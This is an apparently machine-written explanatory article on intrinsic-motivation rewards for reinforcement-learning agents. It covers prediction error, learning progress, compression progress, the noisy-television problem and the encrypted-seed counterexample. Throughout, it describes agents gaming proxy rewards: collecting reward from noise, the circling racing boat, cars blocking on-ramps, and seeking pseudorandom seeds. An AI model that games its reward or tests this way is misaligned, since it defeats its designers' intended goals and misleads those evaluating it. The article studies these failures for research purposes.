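# When AI agents maximise a measure of learning or complexity instead of the real thing

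## How an agent can be rewarded for learning

An agent is a program that observes its surroundings, acts on them, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a number called reward. Usually the reward comes from outside the agent, such as points in a game or a mark for each test that its code passes. Since about 1990 researchers have also built agents that earn reward for learning itself, and trainers now use the same idea to choose practice problems for language models. Learning can't be measured directly, so designers reward something they can compute, such as how badly the agent predicted its last observation or how much its predictions have lately improved. Such a number is a proxy, a measurable quantity that the agent maximises in place of the intended goal, which might be a model that predicts well or a solver that can handle problems it has never seen. The agent may raise the proxy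 while the intended learning stalls or even reverses.

### Reward from inside the agent

In reinforcement learning, an agent improves by trial and error. At each time step it is in a state s, takes an action a, and arrives in a new state s′ with a reward r. Its rule for choosing actions is called its policy. Training changes the policy to raise the expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount γ is at most 1 and usually makes later rewards count for less. Because this sum is the only specification of what the agent should do, training will tend to produce any behaviour that raises it, including odd behaviour that nobody thought of.

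Many agents contain a world model, which takes the current state and a possible action and predicts what the agent will observe next. A decent world model lets the agent practise in simulated episodes, and a designer can also build a reward from the model's prediction errors. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) calls a reward intrinsic when the agent computes it only from what it has observed in its lifetime, without access to hidden facts about the environment. Such a reward does not depend on success at an outside task.

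The most common reason to reward an agent for learning is that outside rewards are rare. A robot that earns reward only for unlocking a door may try for days without success, and until it succeeds it has nothing to learn from. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) offers intrinsic motivation as a solution. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) gives a more careful version of the argument. A universal learner with unlimited computing time would discover by itself whether curiosity helps, so in principle nobody needs to build curiosity in. But real machines have limited time, and Schmidhuber thinks curiosity is useful enough in general that designers should build it in and save the agent the search. He openly assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help an agent predict the future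 and solve the tasks people set it, and he explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity does harm.

Trainers of language models face the same problem. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) describes a method for fine-tuning a language model on many decision-making tasks, and contrasts this with ordinary pretraining on text, where a model can generally make some progress on any sample. An agent given a task far too hard for it produces only failures, which teach it nothing, and each attempt costs money to generate. Trainers therefore want a number they can use to identify, in advance, the tasks on which the model can still improve.

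Another, more awkward reason is that often no one can write the goal down. "Learn something worthwhile" has no formula, and a designer who could list the worthwhile discoveries beforehand would hardly need the agent to make them. Belikov compares this to the situation of living things, which have no reward function from nature and must have evolved some preferences of their own. The comparison is somewhat encouraging, but it gives no reason to think that any particular formula captures those preferences.

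### What designers measure

The simplest proxy is prediction error. The agent earns the distance between what its world model f predicted and what then happened:

reward = ‖s′ − f(s, a)‖

If the model gives probabilities rather than a single guess, its error on an observation x is naturally measured in bits, as −log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the probability the model assigned to x beforehand. An outcome with probability 1/2 gives an error of 1 bit, one with probability 1/8 gives 3 bits, and one the model was certain of gives 0. This error is also the length of the best code for x under that model, so predicting well and compressing well are the same skill. The reward is based on the idea that surprise marks what the agent does not yet understand.

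Learning progress pays for a fall in the error, and ignores its size. In Belikov's strict version the reward is the distance by which a new observation shifts the agent's beliefs about the right settings for its model. In practice designers approximate this by scoring the model before and after an update on the same observation:

reward = ‖s′ − f_old(s, a)‖ − ‖s′ − f_new(s, a)‖

When an agent has tasks it can succeed or fail at, designers can use its success rates to measure learning. *Control What You Can* (2019) defines progress on a task as the change in success rate divided by the number of attempts over which it changed. *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (2021), a study in the video game Minecraft, describes how such a measure changes as the agent learns a task. It rises when the agent starts to improve, levels off while the success rate climbs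 steadily, and returns to zero once the agent has nothing left to learn. The measure lags behind the agent's actual progress because it compares two running averages that themselves lag. One of many related measures, included in the survey *Adapting Behaviour via Intrinsic Reward* (2019), rewards the agent for how much its internal weights change, which is progress only if the changes are improvements.

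Compression progress is Schmidhuber's own proposal. The agent stores its whole history h of observations and actions, a compressor keeps trying to shorten that record, and the agent earns the bits saved:

reward = C(old, h) − C(new, h)

Here C is the length of the compressed history. If an agent's record takes 800 bits under the old compressor and 650 under the improved one, the reward is 150. His model for this is physics. Newton's law of gravity is a short piece of code that greatly shortens any record of falling apples, and general relativity saved further bits by explaining deviations that Newton's law could not. He insists that both compressors be run on the same data, because otherwise easier data could be mistaken for a better compressor.

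The learnability score belongs to a training task, and it usually guides whoever or whatever picks the tasks. If the learner solves a task with probability p, the score is

p(1 − p)

A task that the learner solves with probability p scores p(1 − p). The score is highest, at 0.25, for a task solved half the time. It is 0.09 for a task solved nine times in ten, and zero for one that is always or never solved. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) gives three grounds for the formula. First, p is the chance of a success to learn from and 1 − p is the room for improvement, so their product is a sort of expected improvement. Second, the product is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, which measures how inconsistent the learner is. Third, Tzannetos and colleagues had derived the formula for two simple learning settings, in which picking the highest-scoring task at each step is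 the same as greedily maximising expected improvement. Only the derivation proves anything about learning, so outside those two settings the score is a sensible heuristic. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) still reports it as a measure of how close tasks are to what the agent can currently learn.

Novelty scores reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states, typically in inverse proportion to how often it has visited them. Complexity scores reward an agent or an evolutionary process for producing intricate things, though researchers disagree about how to define intricacy.

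### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart joked to a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities try to use it for control. His own account, published on a central-banking blog as *goodharts law* (2018), traces the remark to the failure of monetary targets. Some weakening of the old relationships was to be expected after the oil shock and inflation of 1973–74, but he was struck that the worst breakdowns came in the quantities the authorities had chosen to target.

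The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997) by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. She was writing about the audit of British universities and drawing on an earlier chapter by Keith Hoskin. Her version is catchier than Goodhart's but too strong, since Goodhart claimed only a tendency. That tendency may have several causes, and David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four.

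In machine learning, the corresponding behaviour is called reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward in a way that does not serve the intended goal. A standard example is a boat in a racing game that spins in circles to collect power-ups instead of following the track. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward hackable if it ranks one policy above another while the true reward ranks them the other way round. In their example, an owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each but rewards a cleaning robot only for the attic. The robot then earns more by cleaning only the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the owner rewards both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible.

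Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies may randomise freely, a proxy can be unhackable only if either it or the true reward function is constant, and so ranks no policy above another. But they call their definitions conservative, because a proxy counts as hackable if any switch between possible policies would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, even if training would never lead to that switch. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built imperfect proxies by hand for a range of environments and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in 5 of 9 settings.

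*Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets a different threshold for reward hacking, which occurs when the policy trained on the proxy does worse, by the true reward, than some baseline policy. In its traffic example, a system that maximises average speed has autonomous cars block the on-ramps, so that the highway flows freely while the cars on the ramps stand still. Typical human driving does better. A baseline is useful for learning agents because the usual complaint is that they learned less than they could have, and judging that requires a comparison.

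### Three sources of data

A small calculation shows how much the choice of proxy matters. Suppose an agent can watch one of three sources for 100 steps. The first repeats a pattern the agent already knows, so the agent's error is 0 bits at every step. The second is a fair coin, so the agent's error stays at 1 bit per step however long it watches. The third is a new pattern the agent can learn, and its error falls linearly from 1.0 bits at the first step to 0.1 bits at the hundredth.

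An agent rewarded for prediction error receives the sum of its errors. For the new pattern, the average error is (1.0 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55 bits, so the total reward over 100 steps is 55 bits. An agent rewarded for learning progress receives the fall in error from each step to the next. These falls add up to the first error minus the last, because the errors in between cancel, so the total reward is 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9 bits.

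| Source | Error per step | Total paid by prediction error | Total paid by learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known pattern | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Fair coin | 1 bit | 100 bits | 0 bits |
| New pattern | 1.0 falling to 0.1 bits | 55 bits | 0.9 bits |

An agent rewarded for prediction error will watch the coin, while one rewarded for learning progress will watch the new pattern. The totals can be compared only within a column, where the source with the highest total is the one the agent will choose. The result does not depend on the error falling in a straight line, because any steady fall from 1.0 to 0.1 bits keeps the new pattern's total prediction error below the coin's 100 bits. Learning reduces the reward for prediction error, so a faster learner earns less. If the error shrinks by the same fraction at every step, most of the learning comes early and the total drops from 55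 bits to about 39.

Compression progress gives the same ranking as learning progress. Suppose the agent re-encodes its record once, at the end. The record of the new pattern takes 100 bits under the agent's initial model and 10 under its final model, a saving of 90. The coin's record takes 100 bits under both models, a saving of 0.

*Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (Mittal and Gupta, 2026) explains why an agent cannot keep getting rewarded for learning to predict a coin. The average error of any model, in bits, equals the randomness of the source plus a penalty for the model's mistakes, which is never negative. For a fair coin, the randomness is exactly 1 bit. An agent that wrongly expects heads nine times in ten starts with an average error of about 1.74 bits, so it can make roughly 0.74 bits of progress in total by correcting itself. After that, only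 noise remains, which no model can learn to predict. Schmidhuber makes the same point with a camera in the dark, whose record is perfectly predictable, and another facing a screen of white noise, whose record is unpredictable. Neither record allows any further compression.

If the task is to predict the next coin toss, the agent succeeds half the time, so p = 0.5 and the learnability score stays at its maximum of 0.25 however many times the coin is tossed. The success rate alone doesn't show whether the agent is halfway to mastering a task or will never master it.

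### Two separate questions

A reward for learning can fail because it doesn't measure learning, or because the agent learns something nobody wanted it to learn. These problems are easy to confuse because the coin example has both. An agent rewarded for prediction error gets full reward for predicting coin tosses even though it learns nothing, and nobody wanted it to learn about coin tosses in the first place.

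Belikov discusses a reward called information gain, which is based on how much an observation changes the agent's estimate of the state of the world. An agent watching a fair die earns about 2.6 bits for every throw, for ever, because it did not know which face would come up and now it does. This is a correct measure of the information gained, but it doesn't take into account whether the information is worth having. A reward for learning progress has the same weakness. A new pattern that earns 0.9 bits would earn the same amount whether it was a law of motion or the flicker of a faulty lamp.

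To check whether the agent has learned, a designer can test it on held-out data (data not used in training). But an agent that has mastered the flicker will pass a held-out test on flicker, so someone still has to decide whether the flicker was worth knowing.

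## Agents paid for surprise: the noisy television

An agent rewarded for its prediction errors can collect reward forever from a source of irreducible noise, such as the coin in the three-source example. Researchers have known about this since 1991 and call it the noisy-television problem, after a screen of static whose next image no model can predict. Most remedies since then work against some kinds of noise but not others.

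### The first curious agents

Schmidhuber (1991), in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*, proposed rewarding an agent whenever its world model mispredicted what happened. The agent would learn to bring about situations that its model predicted badly. The scheme relies on the model's errors shrinking with practice, so that the reward fades and the agent moves on, an effect he called boredom.

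*Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) identifies the flaw in rewarding an agent for its prediction errors, which never shrink in random parts of the environment. To fix this, Schmidhuber added a second network, the confidence module, which learned how large the world model's error tended to be in each situation. The agent earned reward when this estimated error fell, an early form of the learning-progress reward.

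He tested this in a small world of 100 states, where some responses were random and others fixed. The world model's error on the fixed responses fell up to ten times faster than under random exploration. But he didn't compare his agent with one rewarded for raw error, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from ignoring noise. He also noticed that some parts of an environment are predictable but hard to learn, and that an agent that should start with the easy parts needs to estimate how hard each part will be.

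### Predicting only what the agent can affect

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, knew of the learning-progress proposal but wrote that there was no computationally feasible way to measure progress. They kept prediction error as the reward and changed what the agent has to predict.

Pathak and colleagues give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. Predicting the position of every leaf is hopeless, so an agent rewarded for its errors in predicting pixels would watch the leaves indefinitely. They sort the things that can change what the agent sees into three kinds: things the agent controls, things it doesn't control but that can affect it (such as a vehicle with another driver), and things it doesn't control and that can't affect it, such as the leaves. They wanted the agent to predict the first two kinds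 and ignore the third.

Their curiosity module has three parts. An encoder turns each image s into a shorter list of numbers φ(s), called features. An inverse model receives the features of two successive images and guesses which action the agent took between them. Training adjusts the encoder and the inverse model together to improve these guesses, so the encoder tends to keep whatever helps to identify the action. Finally, a forward model takes the current features and the action and predicts the next features. Its error is the reward:

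reward = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Here φ̂(s′) is the prediction and η sets the scale. The movement of the leaves carries no information about the agent's action, so training does not push the encoder to represent the movement, and the agent gets no reward for failing to predict it.

Pathak and colleagues tested this in a 3D game in which the agent had to find an object 270 steps away by the shortest route. They replaced 40% of the agent's image with white noise. The agent with the curiosity module still achieved a perfect score, but an otherwise similar agent that predicted pixels did much worse than it had without the noise.

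The white noise in that test had nothing to do with the agent's actions, but an agent can also trigger noise itself. Suppose one button switches a television to a random channel. A sudden change of picture is then strong evidence that the agent pressed the button, so training encourages the encoder to keep the picture. The forward model can't predict which channel will appear. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) lists this as a known weakness of the module.

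The module may also discard too much. Pathak and colleagues wanted it to keep things like a vehicle with another driver, but its training does not directly push the encoder to represent such a vehicle unless the vehicle helps to identify the agent's own action.

### A television in the maze

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in 54 environments, most of them Atari games, and rewarded them only for prediction error. Agents using the curiosity module's features still scored more points than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers lead players from one novelty to the next, so an agent that seeks novelty often scores points too. They saw no trouble from noise in these games and had to build an environment to demonstrate the problem.

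The experiment used a simulated 3D maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and could move forward, turn left or right by 15 degrees, or do nothing. It earned 1 point for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. Agents trained on this reward alone never found the goal. Agents that also received a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time.

Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random, so it could produce an unpredictable picture at any time. They tested two kinds of agent, one predicting the curiosity module's features and one predicting features from a fixed random network. The television drastically slowed learning in both, although some agents reached the goal consistently after long enough training. The agents still received a point for reaching the goal, which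 may be why some of them succeeded. The published curves show this reward and not how much of the maze the agents visited, so the experiment demonstrates a long delay in solving the task and only indirectly a loss of exploration.

As with the coin, even a perfect world model can't remove the reward for random events, and training favours the most unpredictable ones. Burda and colleagues add that events that aren't random can cause the same problem if the agent can't predict them, whether because its learning algorithm is poor, its model is too simple for the task or it sees only part of the world.

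### Predicting a fixed random network

Later that year, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, gave the agent a prediction problem with no randomness in it. They took a neural network with random weights, called the target, and never trained it. A second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce the target's output on the observations the agent has collected. For an observation x the reward is

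reward = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

where f is the target and f̂ the predictor. The target's output means nothing in itself. But a neural network tends to make smaller errors on inputs like those it has trained on, so a large error suggests that x is unfamiliar.

An ordinary world model has to predict a coin toss before the coin lands. Here the agent has already seen the result, and the predictor only has to work out the target's output for a picture of heads or tails. Each picture has exactly one correct output, and the predictor learns both after a few tosses. Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too little training data, randomness in the thing predicted, a model that lacks the information or capacity to predict it, and training that fails to find the best available model. Their method removes the second and third causes, because the designer can choose a target that the predictor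 can copy. They want to reward error that comes from too little data, but a failure of training can still inflate the reward.

They also found the noisy-television problem in a game to which nobody had added a television. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent rewarded for failing to predict the next observation ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game was set to occasionally repeat the agent's previous action at random, so an agent near a doorway couldn't predict whether its next step would take it through. Its average final score was 400, compared with 2,497 for an agent without any curiosity reward and 8,152 for one using random network distillation.

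Random network distillation doesn't filter out noise that keeps producing new observations, such as a screen of static that can show the predictor an unfamiliar image at every step. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), an agent carried a television through a 3D maze and could watch it at any time. Random network distillation assigned its highest rewards to the television. Adding a memory of past surprises weakened the agent's attraction to the television but didn't remove it.

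*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) describes a milder case. In one room of a four-room maze, the observation included an extra number that changed at random at every step. An agent using random network distillation spent roughly two to four times as long in that room as a comparison agent trained to reach goals. It also visited 91% of all possible states, compared with 36% for the other agent, because every value of the random number counted as a separate state. Counting states visited would therefore have made the agent that was collecting noise look like the better explorer. The noise did little practical damage, lowering that agent's success rate by about 11% and the comparison agent's by 8%.

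Even without noise, unfamiliarity can be a poor guide to what is worth learning. Burda and colleagues noticed that once their agent had collected all the game points it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with hazards, jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers suggest that these moments are hard to achieve and so stay rare in the agent's experience, which means the predictor remains bad at predicting them.

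### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, drew on psychology when they returned to Schmidhuber's remedy of rewarding improvement. Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, let people choose freely among learning activities, and reported evidence that people guide their choices by learning progress and by simpler measures such as the percentage of correct answers. A later study by Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024), *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, also supports the role of progress. In it, 102 children played a touchscreen game in which they guessed where characters were hiding, and they tended to choose characters that were newer to them and offered more progress. Hou and colleagues took only learning progress from this research, so their agent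 uses fewer signals than people appear to use.

They define the noisy-television problem by splitting the agent's next observation into two parts:

o′ = g(s′, a) + ε

The first part, g(s′, a), follows from the new state and the action, so a model can learn it. The second, ε, is noise unrelated to how the environment works. As ε grows, it dominates the observation and therefore any reward based on error or novelty. The definition covers both a television that is already on and one the agent switches on with a remote control.

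Learning Progress Monitoring uses two models. A dynamics model predicts the next observation, and its score is the logarithm of its mean squared error. An error model learns to predict the score that the dynamics model would have had before its latest update, using a short queue of recent errors. The reward is the difference:

reward = (expected log error before the update) − (actual log error now)

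If the squared error for a corridor falls from 0.08 to 0.04, the reward is log 0.08 − log 0.04, or about 0.69. If the error for a screen of static is 0.08 before and after the update, the reward is 0. Because the error model gives an average, the reward for static still varies from frame to frame, but the variations should cancel out over time. The agent earns no progress reward until the queue is full.

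Hou and colleagues claim to prove that this reward is a "monotone indicator" of information gain, meaning how far the data shift the model's beliefs about its own settings. Their theorem gives only a lower bound, in which the reward is at least a constant times the information gain. Under certain conditions, one is zero exactly when the other is. This doesn't guarantee that the reward ranks observations by information gain, because an observation with a small gain could still get a higher reward than one with a large gain. The proof also assumes well-behaved Gaussian noise. The theorem supports the claim that pure noise gets no reward, but it is weak support for using the reward to rank things worth learning.

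Their argument for having an error model at all is weaker. They prove that comparing the new model with a single older one could give a negative reward even when the agent has learned something. But their counterexample needs an older model that fits the data better than the new one. That can happen only if the new model isn't the best possible fit, and they recommend using the best possible fit.

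The experiments are better evidence for the method. In the first, which used images of handwritten digits, a 0 was always followed by the same 0, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. Under Learning Progress Monitoring, the rewards for both fell to about zero after roughly 150 steps. A rival method from *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, which estimates the noise and subtracts it from the error, needed about 400 steps and favoured the random digits for a while. Another rival, EDT, which rewards states far from those already visited in the same episode, never stopped favouring the random digits.

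The second experiment measured exploration in a three-room 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit. In one version, a wall in the middle room showed random pixels. In another, the agent saw an unrelated photograph whenever it stood idle. The third had no noise. Learning Progress Monitoring reached the most places in both noisy versions, averaging 1,434 with the pixel wall and 1,340 with the photographs. Hou and colleagues write that it also came first without noise, but the caption of their graph lists EDT first there, with 1,276. Their reported average for Learning Progress Monitoring over the three versions, 1,347.6, implies about 1,269 without noise, which agrees with the caption and is only about 7 places fewer than EDT.

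It lost more in MountainCar, a control task in which a car must build up speed to climb a hill. Hou and colleagues divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many each agent visited. The noisy version had an extra action that froze the car and returned random observations. EME, one of the rivals, rewards differences between states, as measured by a learned distance, and the ensemble rewards disagreement among several world models.

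| Method | Cells visited without noise | Cells visited with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Ensemble | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| EDT | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| EME | 89.2% | 32.5% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Noise subtraction | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Curiosity module | 90.9% | 12.8% |

The curiosity module's exploration collapsed, as one would expect when the agent triggers the noise itself. Learning Progress Monitoring's exploration fell the least when noise was added, but four other methods explored more than it did in the version without noise. Its lead over the ensemble in the noisy version is also uncertain, because each method had only five runs and Learning Progress Monitoring's results varied by about 15 percentage points either way.

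In Atari games with the same photograph noise, Learning Progress Monitoring came first in 4 of 6 comparisons. Its score in Space Invaders fell by 3.9% when the noise was added, while EME, the best method without noise, lost its entire score. In Montezuma's Revenge it reached a meaningful score within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed 40 million or more. Learning Progress Monitoring did no better than the curiosity module in a small maze with deadly lava.

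These are good results against the kind of noise Hou and colleagues defined, which is unrelated to anything in the environment. But they measure exploration and game scores, not whether the agent ended up with a better world model. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tests a similar reward more directly, based on the cumulative improvement in prediction error. The agent explores a grid of 900 cells, half of which always show the same pattern while the other half show new random patterns on each visit. The main measure is the world model's error on the 450 learnable cells, checked every 100 steps, so an agent gets no credit for visiting noise. The comparison includes a reference method that is given the true noise level in advance, which an ordinary agent would have to discover.

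### The cost of measuring progress

Progress is hard to measure because it is a small change in a number that fluctuates. In the three-source example, the average error on the learnable pattern fell by about 0.009 bits per step. If individual errors scatter around this average with a standard deviation of 0.3 bits, the difference between two single errors has a standard deviation of about 0.42 bits, almost fifty times the progress the agent is trying to detect. If the agent instead compares the averages of two successive blocks of steps, each block needs about 21 steps before the expected progress is twice the statistical error. For a pattern learned ten times more slowly, each block needs about 96 steps. Until then the agent can't reliably tell slow learning from noise, so an agent designed to abandon noise quickly will also tend to abandon difficult subjects.

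*Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) points out a problem that averaging can't fix. A network's error can stay flat, or even rise, while the network is still changing in useful ways. A reward based on the change in error then wrongly indicates that learning has stopped or reversed. On this view, Learning Progress Monitoring estimates the change in error better, but that change may be the wrong thing to estimate. The paper proposes measuring how the network's weights move during training instead. This is also a proxy, as the paper acknowledges, and weights can move without any improvement in prediction.

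Noise can also hide real progress. In the corridor above, halving the squared error earned a reward of 0.69. Suppose instead that half of the original 0.08 was irreducible noise and the agent halves the rest. The total falls only to 0.06, so the logarithmic reward is log(0.08/0.06), or about 0.29. The agent has halved the error it could reduce, but it earns less than half as much as it did in the corridor. Training will therefore favour clean subjects over noisy ones, even though many subjects worth learning are noisy.

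Learning progress is hard to measure in some learners. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) considers models that adapt by reading their recent history, without changing their weights. The standard formula for rewarding learning progress scores the old and new models on an observation that the new model has already seen. An in-context learner's ordinary prediction errors come from observations it has not seen yet, so they can't be used to compute this reward in general environments.

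Researchers also disagree about what to do when predictions get worse. Under the usual formula, the reward becomes negative, which may drive an agent away from a familiar place that has changed and needs learning again. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, propose rewarding the size of the change whatever its direction. That would keep the agent interested, but random rises and falls in error would no longer cancel out, so noise would add to the reward. With errors that scatter by 0.3 bits, the absolute difference between two single errors averages about 0.34 bits even when the agent is learning nothing. Unless the agent averages its errors first, it is again rewarded for watching the noisy television.

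## Compression progress and the encrypted-data counterexample

An agent rewarded for compression progress earns nothing from watching coin flips or a screen of static. Schmidhuber believed that the same reward explains why people do science, make art and laugh at jokes. In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, and Steve Rayhawk each described data that looks like noise until the agent sees a short key, which lets it compress the data to almost nothing. An agent would make compression progress faster with such data than by doing science, but would learn little more than the key.

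### One drive for science, art and jokes

The reward for compression progress, C(old, h) − C(new, h), depends on how the designer measures C, the cost of storing the agent's history h. *Driven by Compression Progress* offers two definitions. The first counts only the length l(p), in bits, of the program p that reproduces the history. The second also counts the number of steps τ(p, h) that the program needs to print the history:

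C = l(p)

C = l(p) + log₂ τ(p, h)

The choice of definition matters a great deal for the counterexample. Under the second definition, saving one bit offsets a doubling of the running time, so a program that is 10 bits shorter but runs 1,024 times as long gets the same score.

Schmidhuber bases a theory of taste on the reward. He defines a thing's beauty by how few bits an observer needs to encode it, given what the observer already knows. A face close to the average of the faces someone has seen needs few extra bits, so that person should find it beautiful. He defines interest as the rate at which the number of bits is falling, so a beautiful thing becomes boring once the observer has learned what makes it simple. By this definition, a song the listener has just heard ten times is uninteresting, and so is one with a completely unfamiliar rhythm and tonality. The most interesting songs have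 patterns that are new to the listener but quick to learn.

The same account covers jokes and science. A comedian combines familiar things in an unexpected way, so that the whole has a shorter description than its parts do separately, and the listener laughs on discovering this. Schmidhuber compares this laugh to the grin he noticed in the mirror whenever he made progress at juggling three balls. The main difference between scientists and artists is that scientists write down the regularity they have found.

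Most of the support for this in *Driven by Compression Progress* is anecdotal, as Schmidhuber admits. He proposes experiments in which people would rate their enjoyment while learning to predict a sequence, to see whether enjoyment peaks when their predictions improve fastest. Later studies by Ten, Poli and their colleagues found that learning progress partly guides what people choose to do, but they used simple learning games, not paintings or jokes. The New Atlantis (2009), reporting on Schmidhuber's talk about the theory, objected that viewers of a Jackson Pollock painting enjoy the painting itself, not any simple equations that might lie behind it.

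### A device that reveals its key

Schmidhuber gave that talk in October 2009 at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, and Yudkowsky raised his objection in the question period. He recounts this in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)'s *AI Alignment*, the transcript of a talk he gave at Stanford in 2016. He said an agent would earn the most compression progress by building something that encrypts a stream of ones and zeros with a secret key and then reveals the key. Encryption makes even a regular stream look random, so the agent's record grows by one bit for every bit it watches. When the key appears, the agent can decrypt everything it has watched and finds, say, nothing but ones.

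The secret has to come from outside the agent. *Unforeseen maximum*, an article on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, specifies objects that generate their secrets internally. If the agent picked the key itself, its stored history would already contain it, and a good compressor could use it immediately.

*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) reports Rayhawk's version, which needs no message to encrypt. It uses a pseudorandom generator, a short program that stretches a short string of bits, called the seed, into a long sequence that no practical test can distinguish from coin tosses. The agent sees the sequence first and the seed afterwards. The two versions are closely related because many ciphers combine a message with a pseudorandom sequence, and if the message is all zeros, the result is the pseudorandom sequence itself.

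Suppose the seed has 256 bits, the generator takes 2,000 bits to write down, and the agent watches a million bits of output before it sees the seed. The old compressor stores everything verbatim, so the sequence and the seed together take 1,000,256 bits. The new compressor stores only the seed and the generator, which take 2,256 bits, so the agent's reward is 998,000 bits. For a second seed, the agent has already stored the generator, so the additional storage needed falls from 1,000,256 bits to 256 and the reward is 1,000,000 bits. The agent can repeat this for as long as the device keeps producing new seeds, and there are 2^256 possible seeds.

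The device gives the agent close to the largest possible reward. If the compressor can always fall back on storing raw data, each new bit adds at most one bit to the record, and the agent can only save bits it had to store. Its total reward therefore can't exceed one bit for every bit it observes, and the device yields about 0.9997 bits. The learnable pattern in the three-source example yielded 0.9 bits per step, and real measurements usually contain noise that no theory can compress.

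Compression progress measures real learning here, unlike prediction error in the coin example. Once the agent has the seed, it can predict every later bit of the same sequence, and a test on held-out data from that sequence would confirm this. But nobody wanted it to learn the seed. Schmidhuber points out that the decimal digits of π look random to a simple statistical learner, although a very short program prints them all. For a compressor, discovering that program is the same kind of achievement as discovering a seed, even though π is useful throughout mathematics and physics and a seed is useful only for predicting its own sequence.

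### Which agents can profit from a seed

Looks argues that the trick depends on how the agent weighs a program's length against its running time, and on which programs it can find. He first considers an agent that ignores running time. It doesn't need to see the seed, because a short program can try every possible seed, compare each output with a stored opening stretch of the sequence, and continue with the seed that matches. This program is about as short as one with the seed written into it, so seeing the seed doesn't help the agent compress the sequence, and the objection doesn't apply to it.

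Looks then considers a measure that includes the logarithm of the running time, as Schmidhuber's second definition does. He assumes a seed of n bits and a sequence of 2^n bits. Trying all seeds takes roughly n × 2^n steps, but printing the sequence already takes 2^n steps. The search therefore multiplies the running time by only about n, and seeing the seed saves only about log₂ n bits. For a 20-bit seed and a sequence of roughly a million bits, the saving is about 4 bits.

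This result is only partly reassuring, because a 20-bit seed has about a million possible values and an ordinary computer can try them all. Real cryptographic keys are far longer in proportion to the data they protect. With a 256-bit seed, the search takes about 256 × 2^256 = 2^264 steps, while printing a million bits takes about 2^20. Seeing the seed then saves 264 − 20 = 244 bits. The length of the sequence has little effect on the saving, which would be about 254 bits for a sequence of only a thousand bits. An agent could ask for many short sequences, each followed by its seed, and earn about a fifth of a bit for every bit it watched. Counting running time therefore greatly reduces the reward per sequence but doesn't eliminate it.

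Both calculations also assume the agent has programs that nobody could run. The search would take 2^264 steps, or about 3 × 10^79, and Schmidhuber's procedure requires the agent to test its compressors on its history. A real agent would have to store the sequence uncompressed and would earn the full million bits when the seed appeared. Looks reaches the same conclusion. The objection fails for agents with unlimited computing time, but Schmidhuber designed the reward for agents that don't have it.

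An agent can also be too weak to benefit from having the seed. For example, a small neural network that predicts each bit from the last few couldn't use it to run the generator.

| Compressor | Reward for a million bits and their first 256-bit seed |
|---|---|
| Cannot run the generator | 0 bits |
| Can run the generator but not search for the seed | 998,000 bits |
| Ideal, with running time counted logarithmically | about 244 bits |
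| Ideal, with running time free | about 0 bits |

The curious agents in the maze and Atari experiments belong in the first row, and agents that can write and run programs belong in the second. No physical machine could reach the last two rows.

### Paying only for important data

Looks suggests weighting the data by importance before the agent starts. The agent would then be rewarded for compressing books or pictures of human faces, but not for compressing a pseudorandom sequence. He calls this "weighted compression progress" and admits it is less elegant than the original, though perhaps more practical.

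The repair gives up Schmidhuber's goal of a single principle that explains why people care about faces, music and mathematics. With weights, the explanation lies mostly in the list of things that matter, and compression only determines how interest in them rises and falls. Looks accepts this for human beings. He thinks people care about faces and personal relationships from the start, and that even music and mathematics are worth compressing only because they grow out of bodily experience. A designer who adopts his repair has to write down what is worth knowing, which curiosity was supposed to make unnecessary.

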